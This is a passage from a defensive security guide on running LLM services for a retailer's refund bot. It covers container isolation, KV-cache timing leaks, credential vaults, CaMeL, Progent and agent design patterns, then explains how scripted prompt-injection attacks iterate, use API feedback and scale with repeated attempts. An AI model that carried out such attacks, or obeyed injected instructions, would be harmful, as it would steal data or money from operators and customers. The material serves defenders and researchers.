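The serving software comes from outside too. NewMaxx mentions that the serving framework Xinference and the Python package Lightning were both compromised in April 2026. Ollama's updater for Windows had a function that should have verified each download, but it accepted all of them. An attacker who could interfere with the update traffic could install a program that ran every time the user logged in. Ollama had not published a fix by 10 May, so NewMaxx recommended turning off automatic downloads.

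The usual protection is to pin everything the service loads to a digest instead of a label such as "latest". A digest is a value calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file changes it. The retailer records the digests of the image and the model file it has tested, and its deployment software rejects anything that doesn't match. If a publisher signs its files, checking the signature also confirms who released them.

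A matching digest shows that the file is the one the retailer tested, but not that it is safe, so the first copy should come from the model's original publisher and be tested away from production. Pinning can also delay security fixes, which is another reason to upgrade monthly. If the retailer had stayed pinned to Ollama 0.17.0, the memory leak would have remained.

Checking the model list on a running server is also worthwhile, because someone may have changed it since deployment. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 1,817 servers, the list included models loaded from a bare network address instead of a named registry.

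### Limiting what an intruder can do inside the container

Some flaws will reach production before anyone knows about them. The container's settings then determine how much an intruder gains.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run as an ordinary user instead of root, the all-powerful administrator account | Changes to system files, and many techniques for escaping the container | Some images assume root and need new file permissions |
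| Read-only file system | Installing attack tools, adding or replacing models | Temporary files need their own space, and a new model needs a new deployment |
| No host mounts, which are folders of the host machine that a container can open | Reading the host's files or taking control of its other containers | Model storage and monitoring tools need another arrangement |
| Separate sandbox for code the model writes | Access from that code to the service's memory and keys | Extra infrastructure and a short delay for each task |
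| gVisor | Most direct attacks on the host's kernel | Slower file and network operations, and some programs don't run |
| Virtual machine | Most routes from one customer's workload to another's | More memory, slower starts and harder sharing of graphics processors |

The first three interfere little with an inference server, which only has to load one model and generate text. Many images still run as root because that is the default. Root inside a container is normally the same user as root on the host, so an intruder who escapes the container controls the whole machine.

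A read-only file system would probably have blocked the Ollama leak as well. To exploit it, an attacker had to add a model file and have Ollama save a converted copy, and neither is possible if the model folder is read-only. Most of the other measures in the table would have made no difference, because they limit what an intruder can reach outside the container, and this attacker was reading the memory of a program inside it that was allowed to hold the data.

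The most dangerous host mount is the control socket of Docker or a similar program, because a container with access to it can start other containers with any privileges. Engineers sometimes mount the socket so that a monitoring tool can list the running containers, but no part of the refund service needs it.

Some services run code that their models have written, though the refund service doesn't. If the retailer added an assistant that answered questions about sales by writing and running Python, anyone who could inject a prompt could choose what code it ran. That code should run in a new container for each task, with no keys or network access, and the service should delete the container afterwards. Running the code in the refund application's container would expose the credentials for the payment system.

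### When a shared kernel is too weak

A bug in the shared kernel can let a program in one container take over all the others on the host. Graphics processors add another weak point because containers need privileged software on the host to use them.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides that help. In July 2025 researchers at Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the steps the toolkit performs on the host while a container starts. A malicious image could make one of those steps load code from the image and run it with root privileges on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. The retailer would have been at little risk, since it runs only images it has chosen. The risk was much greater for a cloud provider that runs its customers' images, because one customer could have taken control of a machine that held other customers' models and data.

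gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. A program asks the kernel whenever it needs to open a file or send data, and gVisor handles most of these requests itself. A bug in the host's kernel is then much harder to reach. For work on graphics processors, though, gVisor still passes requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so bugs in the driver remain exposed. It might not have stopped the toolkit flaw either, because the vulnerable step ran outside the container.

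If the cloud provider had given each customer a separate virtual machine and run the toolkit inside it, an attacker who escaped from a container would have reached only that customer's virtual machine.

The choice depends mainly on who supplies the code. A container with the first three measures in the table is reasonable for an inference server that runs the retailer's own pinned image. Code written by the model should run under at least gVisor, since a customer may have influenced it. Where strangers can upload images or programs, as on a public cloud, virtual machines are worth the overhead.

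### How a shared prompt cache leaks text

Two customers' requests can also share a single server process, where no container boundary separates them and information can leak through an optimisation called the KV (key-value) cache. A model must process the whole context before it writes its first word. Many requests start with the same text, such as a long system prompt, so the server saves the intermediate results in this cache. When another request begins with the same words, the server reuses the saved results and replies sooner.

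Another user of the same server can measure that difference by sending a guess at how someone else's prompt begins and timing the response. A fast reply suggests that the guess matches text in the cache. The attacker can then extend the guess one token at a time, without ever having to guess the whole prompt at once. Zhou and colleagues describe PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructed other users' prompts this way by exploiting both cache sharing and the order in which requests are scheduled in serving software such as vLLM and SGLang. Researchers have shown similar leaks from semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning.

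Commercial services have had the same weakness. According to Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues audited 17 API providers in the second half of 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight. Seven of those eight shared the cache between different users. The audit is two years old and can't show what any provider does today, but a company can ask a provider whether it shares cached prompts between customers before signing a contract.

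A company that runs its own server can separate the caches. vLLM, for example, accepts a secret value with each request and reuses cached text only between requests that carry the same value. The retailer could give the refund service one value and the product-search assistant another. Each service could still reuse its own cached system prompt. A separate value for every customer would be safer, but the server would have to process the same refund policy again for each customer.

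SafeKV, a later defence that Zhou and colleagues review, is designed to avoid that slowdown. It examines each prompt and shares only the parts it classifies as non-sensitive. In its developers' tests, it stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average. Compared with giving each user a separate cache, throughput was up to 2.66 times as high and the extra delay before the first token was up to 41% lower. However, the classifier might treat an order number or an unusual complaint as harmless. Separate caches are slower but don't depend on a classifier, so they are easier to justify for a service that handles payments.

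The order of the context also affects how easily a customer can test guesses about other customers' complaints. The refund application puts her own order record before her message, so her request differs from everyone else's soon after the system prompt and she has little opportunity to test guesses. She would have much more control in a chatbot that places the user's message directly after a shared system prompt.

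### A chatbot platform for small businesses on k3s

Few published studies describe a complete service with both container isolation and defences against injection. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one from RMIT University, an open-source platform that lets small companies set up customer-support chatbots without writing code. Each company is a tenant on shared machines, so a fault in the isolation could expose one company's documents to another's customers.

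The platform runs on k3s, a light version of Kubernetes for modest hardware, and connects inexpensive computers at different sites through an encrypted network. Tenants' workloads run in separate containers, and access controls restrict each chatbot to its own company's documents. Before indexing a document for search, the platform removes any personal information it finds, so the chatbot can't leak those details even if the isolation fails.

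Xie and colleagues describe a sensible design for this isolation but did not test it. They report no attempt to reach one tenant's documents from another's chatbot or to escape from a container, and they do not discuss whether tenants share a prompt cache.

They did test the injection defences, on a chatbot for the retailer All Table Sports Australia. One defence was a guard prompt, a set of instructions that told the model to classify attempts to override its rules and refuse them. The other was GenTel-Shield, a separate trained classifier that checks text before the model receives it. The test set contained 250 genuine support questions and 250 attacks, and the researchers ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Ministral-3B. Converted from the percentages they published, the results were:

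| Defence | Attacks caught, out of 250 | False alarms, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Guard prompt | 249 or 250 | 0 |
| GenTel-Shield | 204 | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 1 |

These figures overstate how well the defences work. Xie and colleagues refined the guard prompt repeatedly against known attack patterns, and the test used a fixed set of attacks that did not change after a refusal. The attacks also came from the project that produced GenTel-Shield, so the test probably favoured that classifier. Xie and colleagues caution that the guard prompt may not work as well in other businesses or against new attacks. Their published guard prompt examines only what the user typed, so its score is little evidence of how well it would handle instructions hidden in a tenant's documents.

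The study measured whether the system detected an attack, so the near-zero score in the first row doesn't mean that almost every attack succeeded. A model with no instruction to look for attacks might ignore an injected command and answer the customer's question, but still count as having missed the attack.

The study also reports that chatbots responded 28% to more than 60% faster on the k3s cluster than on servers without k3s. Containers are an unlikely cause, because the tests called all three models through outside APIs. Differences in network connections or in how the two systems were set up are more likely causes. Calling outside models also sent customers' questions out of the private cluster, so its isolation no longer protected them.

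Xie and colleagues state that the platform is not meant for high-stakes decisions without human supervision. That limit allows a chatbot that answers questions about table-tennis tables, but it rules out the retailer's refund service, which can pay out money before an employee has looked at the case.

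## Restricting credentials, tools and network access

The retailer has to plan for an injection that works. If a customer's message gives an attacker control over everything the model writes, the damage depends on which tools the model can call, whose permissions those tools use and where they can send data. The retailer can restrict all three with ordinary software.

### What a hijacked model can reach

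Suppose the refund service launched with four tools. One reads an order and another issues a refund. A third runs database queries, which helped during testing, and the fourth fetches web pages so the model can read couriers' tracking pages.

| Resource | How injected text could reach it | Possible harm | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account token, which identifies a pod to Kubernetes | A tool that reads files or runs code | Whatever the token permits, such as reading stored passwords | Keep the token out of the pod |
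| Cloud metadata address, which gives a rented machine its credentials | The web-page tool | Use of the company's cloud account | Block the address |
| Database role | The query tool | Reading every customer's orders | Read access to one customer's orders |
| Payment tool | An ordinary tool call | Refunds on any order, to any account | Fixed order, amount and destination |
| Outbound connections | The web-page tool | Sending order data to the attacker | A short list of permitted destinations |

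By default, Kubernetes puts a service account token into every pod as a file. The refund service doesn't need access to Kubernetes, so the retailer can switch this off with one setting. None of the four tools reads local files, so an attacker couldn't get the token today, but a new tool that runs code would expose it.

The metadata address, 169.254.169.254 on the large clouds, is a more immediate problem. Programs on a rented machine use it to obtain temporary credentials. If the web-page tool accepts any address, an injected message can make it fetch those credentials. Amazon's newer metadata service requires an extra step that simple page-fetching tools can't perform, but it is safer to block the address for every pod that doesn't need it.

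### Removing tools and using the customer's own rights

Removing tools comes first because a removed tool needs no rules. The service can drop the query tool because it already has a tool that reads orders. It can replace the web-page tool with a function that takes no web address and instead looks up the tracking number in the order record and sends it to the courier's API.

The tools that remain still have more permissions than any customer. This creates the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988 after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to update a billing file. A user who did not have that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output to the billing file, and it overwrote the billing records.

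The same mistake can occur in the refund application. A customer writes that her complaint concerns order 1184, which belongs to her neighbour, and the model requests that order. The database's access check works as designed, but it tests the application's rights instead of the customer's, and the application is allowed to read every order. The neighbour's name and address therefore enter the context and perhaps the reply.

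The remedy is to pass the customer's identity along with each request. The gateway can identify the logged-in customer and give the refund application a signed token with her customer number. The database then returns only her orders. Many databases can enforce this themselves through row-level security, which filters every query by a value such as the customer number. That value has to come from the login and never from the context. In some databases, anyone who can write queries can also change the value, which is another reason to remove the query tool.

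Giving the model only the customer's access rights also limits the damage from indirect injection. Instructions hidden in a courier's note could still expose the data of the customer whose parcel the note describes, but not anyone else's.

### Narrowing each tool's parameters

An attacker can still do harm through a permitted tool by choosing its arguments, the values passed in the call. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term within-tool hijacking for attacks that keep a permitted tool but change a security-relevant argument. If the retailer's refund tool accepts an order number, an amount and a bank account, a list of permitted tools does not stop a refund to the wrong account.

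The refund application can fill in most of these arguments without the model. It can take the order number from the page where the customer filed her complaint, the amount from the order record and the destination from the original payment. The model supplies only its decision and a reason from a fixed list. If the retailer offers partial refunds, the model can propose an amount, and the application caps it at the price paid minus any earlier refund.

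An attacker who completely controls the model can then get a 49-euro refund for her own kettle, paid to the card used to buy it. Whether an employee should approve the refund is a separate business decision.

### Keeping credentials outside the context

Some developers put an API key in the system prompt or a tool description so that the model can include it in its calls. The model may then repeat the key in a reply. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a key may also end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Deleting it from the prompt leaves those copies in place, so the company has to replace the key.

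A model doesn't need access to a credential to use a tool. It can name the tool, and the surrounding software can add the credential after the model has finished writing. Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, which works this way. In this product, code that an agent runs receives only an identifier for each outside service. When the code sends a request, a separate component adds the credential only if the request goes to the address registered for that service.

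On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, one with access to GitHub and the other with access to FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the secure outcome for each of 16 probes beforehand, and all 16 met it:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that sent it held no credential.
- The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained no recognisable secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
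- Three services that echo back whatever they receive returned no credential.
- OpenAI's API replied that the request had no authentication, so the vault had not sent it the GitHub credential.
- The metadata addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds did not respond within six seconds.

The request to FRED failed because the vault had put the key in a header, a separate field of the request, and FRED requires it in the web address. No secret leaked, but only the GitHub experiment could show that a working credential stayed hidden.

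The study is a modest check of one product by its makers, who all work at Corvic. They did not test redirects, attack the vault itself, or run an injection benchmark against an agent that used it. Their risk ratings are suitably cautious. On a scale up to 25, they judge that the vault lowers the risk of pasting a key into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk of excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. A hijacked refund model could still request a payment through the vault without seeing the payment key.

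Credentials should also expire quickly. The refund application could obtain a token that permits one refund on one order and expires after five minutes, so a copy in an old log would be useless. But a fast thief can use a token before it expires. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that stole 53 decoy Amazon keys in six days and tried each one on a language model within ten seconds. Against thieves this fast, restricting the token to one order matters more than the five-minute limit.

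### Blocking outbound traffic

Kubernetes lets pods connect to any outside address by default. A network policy can let the refund application connect only to the inference server, the order database, the payment system, the courier's API and the DNS service. An attacker who made the application send data would then have few places to send it.

Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, so an engineer should try a forbidden connection from inside the pod to check that it is blocked. Standard policies also list IP addresses instead of domain names. If a courier's addresses change, the retailer can send the traffic through an outbound proxy that checks the domain name. The proxy should reject redirects to domains that aren't on its list of allowed destinations.

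Restricting the model's credentials, tools and network access does not stop data from leaking through its reply to the customer. If the website displays images in replies, instructions hidden in a seller's product description could make the model add an image link containing the customer's address. The customer's browser would send the address to the seller when it loaded the image. Showing replies as plain text prevents this.

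### HD Moore's two million planted secrets

A company that rents its model from a provider has to leave another outbound route open, because the provider receives the whole context with every request. Any resellers and routing services in between can read it too. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the security company Dragos, reports that his team investigated what happens to these requests by seeding two million prompts with canary tokens, which alert their owner when someone uses them.

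KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos sent canary prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web links and fake secrets, including Amazon keys that worked but opened only empty accounts, where Dragos logged every attempt to use them. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could tell from its use which prompt someone had read and which model, router and privacy setting that prompt had gone through. An image link in each request also revealed the address of any system that fetched the image. Dragos traced about two thousand routes, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

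Attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived.

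At the other two providers, some stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, meaning the provider should not store the prompt after processing it. The flag can't stop an intruder from copying the prompt before then. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well.

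Other people read prompts without breaking in. Sellers on one marketplace offered models at the lowest price and logged buyers' prompts. Somebody on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Dragos also found a router that forwarded some traffic to this marketplace without disclosing it.

The evidence about a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, is harder to interpret. Its systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked against data collection or retention. An opened link doesn't prove misuse, because large US providers opened some too. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) also reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax attributed similar behaviour on its own systems to security monitoring that had extracted links from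 requests and visited some automatically.

One link is stronger evidence that the unnamed laboratory's prompts were still in storage. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, somebody posted it in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had access to a saved copy.

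OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three of them. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

Moore's traps detect only readers who use what they find, so the experiment can't measure how many others copied prompts without using the contents. It does show that a privacy setting doesn't make it safe to put a secret in a prompt. A company that rents a model can reduce its exposure by buying directly from the firm that runs it, and can plant its own canary keys.

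### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The refund service performs one task, so engineers can fix its tools and arguments in advance. A general assistant needs different tools for each request. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets separate limits for each request. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model use tools and another read untrusted text.

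For example, an employee asks an assistant to send the September sales report to the address in a supplier's latest email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the components that would handle this:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to find the email, extract an address and send the report. This model never reads the email.
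2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tool that finds the email.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for the address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the report, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which is a short Python function. If sales reports may go only to addresses in the company's own directory, it blocks the call.

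An instruction hidden in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. The address also keeps its tag. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a recipient that the quarantined model extracts from an email is still marked untrusted when the program fills in the "to" field.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as managing email while exposed to planted instructions to do something else. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. "Provable" means that the interpreter enforces the policies regardless of what the quarantined model writes. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the policies or bugs in the interpreter.

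Garby and colleagues found a gap of that kind, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) confirms in its own extension of CaMeL. A value can keep a trusted tag even though untrusted text determined it. For instance, a plan might set "needs review" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the quarantined model reports a contradiction. If an injection suppresses the report, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted tag. CaMeL also retries after a policy blocks a plan, and the pattern of failures can gradually reveal information.

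The extra models also cost money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the added usage on 17 tasks in which agents operate a desktop computer. With the defense, input rose from 1.8 million to just under 3 million tokens, and output rose from about 13,000 to 456,000. The commercial models cost $5.40, or about 32 cents a task. The defended runs allowed five attempts at each task, so a single attempt may cost less.

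CaMeL trusts the user's request, which is a problem for the refund service because the customer may be the attacker. If the privileged model planned from her complaint, she could ask for a plan that pays her. The trusted request has to be the retailer's instruction to assess a refund, and the customer's message has to go to the quarantined model. Since the retailer's instruction never changes, an engineer can write the plan once as ordinary code. The retailer then gets most of CaMeL's benefit without a planning model.

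### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single agent and checks each tool call before it runs. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow chat messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A second language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Injected text can influence these proposals, so Progent checks each one with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical rules permits anything that another doesn't. Progent automatically applies changes that remove permissions but requires approval for any that add them.

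Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's chat account. An approver has to allow the new tools the agent needs for this. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the second model follows this instruction and proposes to allow outgoing email, the solver identifies a new permission and the approver can refuse it.

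On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. These figures don't show whether Progent is better than CaMeL, because CaMeL's 77% measures completed tasks.

With Progent, only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed human approval, which is manageable for someone supervising their own assistant. A refund service that runs overnight has nobody to approve changes, so it should reject every request for new permissions or use a fixed policy written by an engineer. Progent can also approve all changes automatically, but doing so would remove the protection against injected requests for more access.

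*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, which people find hard to write, and that Progent doesn't protect text the agent shows to users. The rule about Alice also fixes only who receives the message, so an attacker can still change what it tells her. ToolFence goes somewhat further than such rules by also checking where an argument came from. Its developers report far lower overhead than CaMeL's.

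### Six design patterns for agents

Many companies won't need either framework. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six simpler ways to organise an application. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still change |
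|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Which listed action it picks, if the user is the attacker |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
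| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the model with tools handles the results without reading them | The results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before untrusted data arrives, as in CaMeL | The data the program works on |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

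Plan-then-execute is a poor choice for the refund service if the model plans from the customer's message, because the pattern does not protect against instructions in that message. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. The retailer's chatbot could, for instance, turn a question about a late parcel into an order lookup, delete the question and write its reply from the order record alone. The reply would be safer but less personal, because the model could no longer respond to what the customer wrote.

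Refund decisions depend on the complaint, so a model has to read it. The dual LLM pattern fits better here. A model without tools turns the complaint into a few fields, such as the damaged part and a reason from the fixed list. Ordinary code checks that each field has a permitted value before passing the fields on. Free text shouldn't go any further, because the next model to read it would be exposed to the same injection.

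### Tasks that don't fit, and false data

These designs work poorly when the next step depends on what an untrusted document contains. An agent fixing a failed deployment reads an error log, picks a tool based on the log and then reads more output. A planner that chooses its steps before seeing the log can cover only the faults it anticipates. Progent can handle such a task, but somebody has to approve each new permission, and a legitimate request and an attack can look similar, as in the example of Alice's to-do list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and their patterns deliberately rule out arbitrary tasks.

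In the refund service, some unusual complaints don't fit any reason on the fixed list. For example, a customer may write that her parcel contained somebody else's kettle as well as her own. The code should refer such cases to an employee instead of letting the model generate its own reason.

The designs also don't prevent an attacker from supplying false data. A customer with an undamaged kettle can write that the lid arrived cracked, without injecting any instructions. The quarantined model correctly reports "damaged on arrival", and the payment goes to the right card for the right amount. CaMeL could mark the reason as untrusted, but a policy that rejected every untrusted reason would reject every refund, because all the reasons come from customers.

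If a service accepts every complaint without checking it, a customer who falsely reports that her kettle arrived broken gains nothing more by adding a prompt injection. An injection helps her more when the model has to check her claim against other evidence, such as a courier's note that she opened the parcel at the door and found the kettle intact. If the same model call processes both her message and the note, an instruction in her message can make the model report that they agree.

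Map-reduce removes that route by using separate model calls. One reads her message and returns the condition she claims, another reads the courier's note and returns the condition it records, and ordinary code compares the two. She can still make a false claim, but she can't influence how the model reads the note. If the courier didn't record the kettle's condition, the code has nothing to compare her claim with, and a false claim can still cost the retailer 49 euros.

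## How scripted prompt injection works and what repetition adds

A customer who wants the refund model to overlook the courier's note will probably fail on her first try. If the service accepts another message, she can reword her request and try again, and a script can do so hundreds of times an hour. How much this repetition helps her depends mostly on what she can see of the service's reactions and whether the model has a weakness the script can find.

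### The attack loop

In a scripted attack, a program repeatedly proposes a text, sends it to the service, scores the response and revises the text. It stops when an attempt succeeds or when it has used up its attempt budget, the number of tries that the attacker's resources or the service's limits allow. OpenAI built a language model called GPT-Red to attack its own products in this way. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how a GPT model responds and tries again.

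The simplest score records only whether the attack succeeded, such as whether the refund arrived. During a long run of failures, that score doesn't show the program which attempts came closest, so a score that separates a near miss from a complete failure is more useful. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, had a second model grade each response from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. Their program, which searched for jailbreaks rather than injections, kept the texts that had produced partly harmful responses and built later attempts on them.

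The refund service could accidentally give the attacker a graded score. If the model is allowed to propose partial refunds, and a message gets an offer of 10 euros after the previous one got nothing, the attacker can tell which change helped.

### Fixed lists, guided search and trained attackers

The simplest script sends a fixed list of texts that worked on other systems and ignores the responses. A good list still breaks many models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports results on a list that the security company Gray Swan compiled from public competitions. It has 1,804 attacks that carried over well between models, for use in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of breaking Claude Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance of breaking Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For most of the other models, the chance was between 24% and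 53%.

Such figures depend on the list of attacks as well as the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives 4.8% for the same model on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and these additions probably account for much of the rise.

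In a guided search, a language model reads the failed text and the response, then writes a new version. *IterInject* (2026) tested this method on four models in 248 cases each, using planted instructions meant to make an agent steal data or do direct harm. The starting texts alone succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases, and revision raised the total to 635. Among the successful cases, the first success came at about the third attempt on average. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 237 cases, after 1.6 attempts on average, while attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded in only 86, after an average of 6.2.

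With reinforcement learning, most of the work happens before the attack. Developers have an attacking model write many texts and adjust its parameters to make texts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training. The defending models trained at the same time as GPT-Red, and the sample attacks included fraudulent payment instructions (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, a model four months older.

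Attackers with far less money can also train an attack model. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested Climbing the Hill (CtH), a small attack model with 4 billion parameters. They estimate that its three stages of training, against increasingly robust targets, would take about 78 hours on one graphics processor. Against an open model, CtH's first attempt succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for a standard hand-written text.

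CtH writes all its attempts before sending any, so it needs no responses during the attack. Hiding responses therefore helps against a search guided by them but does little against an attacker that has already trained elsewhere.

### What the API gives away

An attacker revising a failed prompt needs to know why it failed. Many services reveal the reason because their developers wanted it for debugging.

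| What the caller can see | How it helps the attacker |
|---|---|
| A detailed error, such as "amount exceeds order total" | It shows that the model obeyed and that only the code behind it refused |
| A filter's verdict | The attacker can work on getting past the filter first and on persuading the model afterwards |
| Tool calls and their arguments | They show how far the attack got |
| The model's explanation of its decision | It may point to the sentence that looked suspicious |
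| Token probabilities, which some APIs return on request | They turn a yes-or-no result into a fine measure of progress |

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attack that adds random tokens to an injected text and keeps those that make the attacker's desired response more probable. After enough rounds, the meaningless additions can make the model produce that response. Withholding the model's probabilities stops this method, but an attacker can still test and revise injections with another of Google's attacks, which assumes access only to the generated text.

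The target's visible tool calls and replies are enough to usefully diagnose why an attack failed. In Damianakis and Psounis's system, a judge model uses them to diagnose each failure, for example that the target treated the injected text as data or detected that it was out of place. The model that writes the attacks then uses this diagnosis to write the next version of the attack.

Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and the limits of its filters before they try anything harmful. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) repeats OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context, including tool descriptions.

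The retailer can return the same short message for every kind of technical failure and keep the details in its own logs. It can also hide tool calls on the website. But it has to tell the customer whether she will get her money, and an attacker's script can use that answer to score each attempt.

### What repetition would add if attempts were independent

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

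1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1%, a single attempt looks harmless, but the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A model that fails one-sixth as often therefore only requires six times as many attempts, here about 4,160 instead of 693. Damianakis and Psounis made about 100 attempts a minute with two graphics processors when they attacked a commercial model. At that speed, the improvement would raise the attacker's time from 7 minutes to 42, unless the service limited her requests.

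The formula also assumes that attempts can turn out differently. If the operator has set the model to always choose the most probable token, an identical message will normally get an identical reply, and the attacker gains nothing by resending it. Many services add some randomness to the choice, so resending the same message can help the attacker.

### Why measured curves flatten

Researchers report the effect of repetition as attack success rate at k (ASR@k), the share of test scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. A scenario usually pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. If the formula holds, the share should climb towards 100% as k increases.

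The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three points on such a curve for an older Claude model. The table compares these points, and results from other tests, with the formula's predictions.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
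| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Fable 5, fixed list | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, coding agent | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% | Anthropic |
| Haiku 5.5, AutoPI | 4.1% | 529 | almost 100% | 6.2% | Damianakis and Psounis |

The formula works fairly well for ten or fifteen attempts but poorly for hundreds, mainly because some scenarios are easier to break than others. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on each of 100 services, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success on every service, about 63 services will break. If the chance is instead 1% on ten services and zero on the other ninety, the average is still 0.1%, but only those ten will break. Unequal chances always put the actual curve below the formula's, because most of the later attempts are made on scenarios that are very hard or impossible to break.

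Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Opus 5 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios, with thinking enabled and without Anthropic's additional filters. About 214 attempts succeeded, or 2.68%. If these successes had been spread evenly, they would have reached nearly every scenario, but 13 of the 40 never broke. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded on 9.26% of attempts, more than three times as many, but broke only four more scenarios, 31 in all. The share of successful attempts is therefore a poor predictor of how many scenarios a persistent attacker can break.

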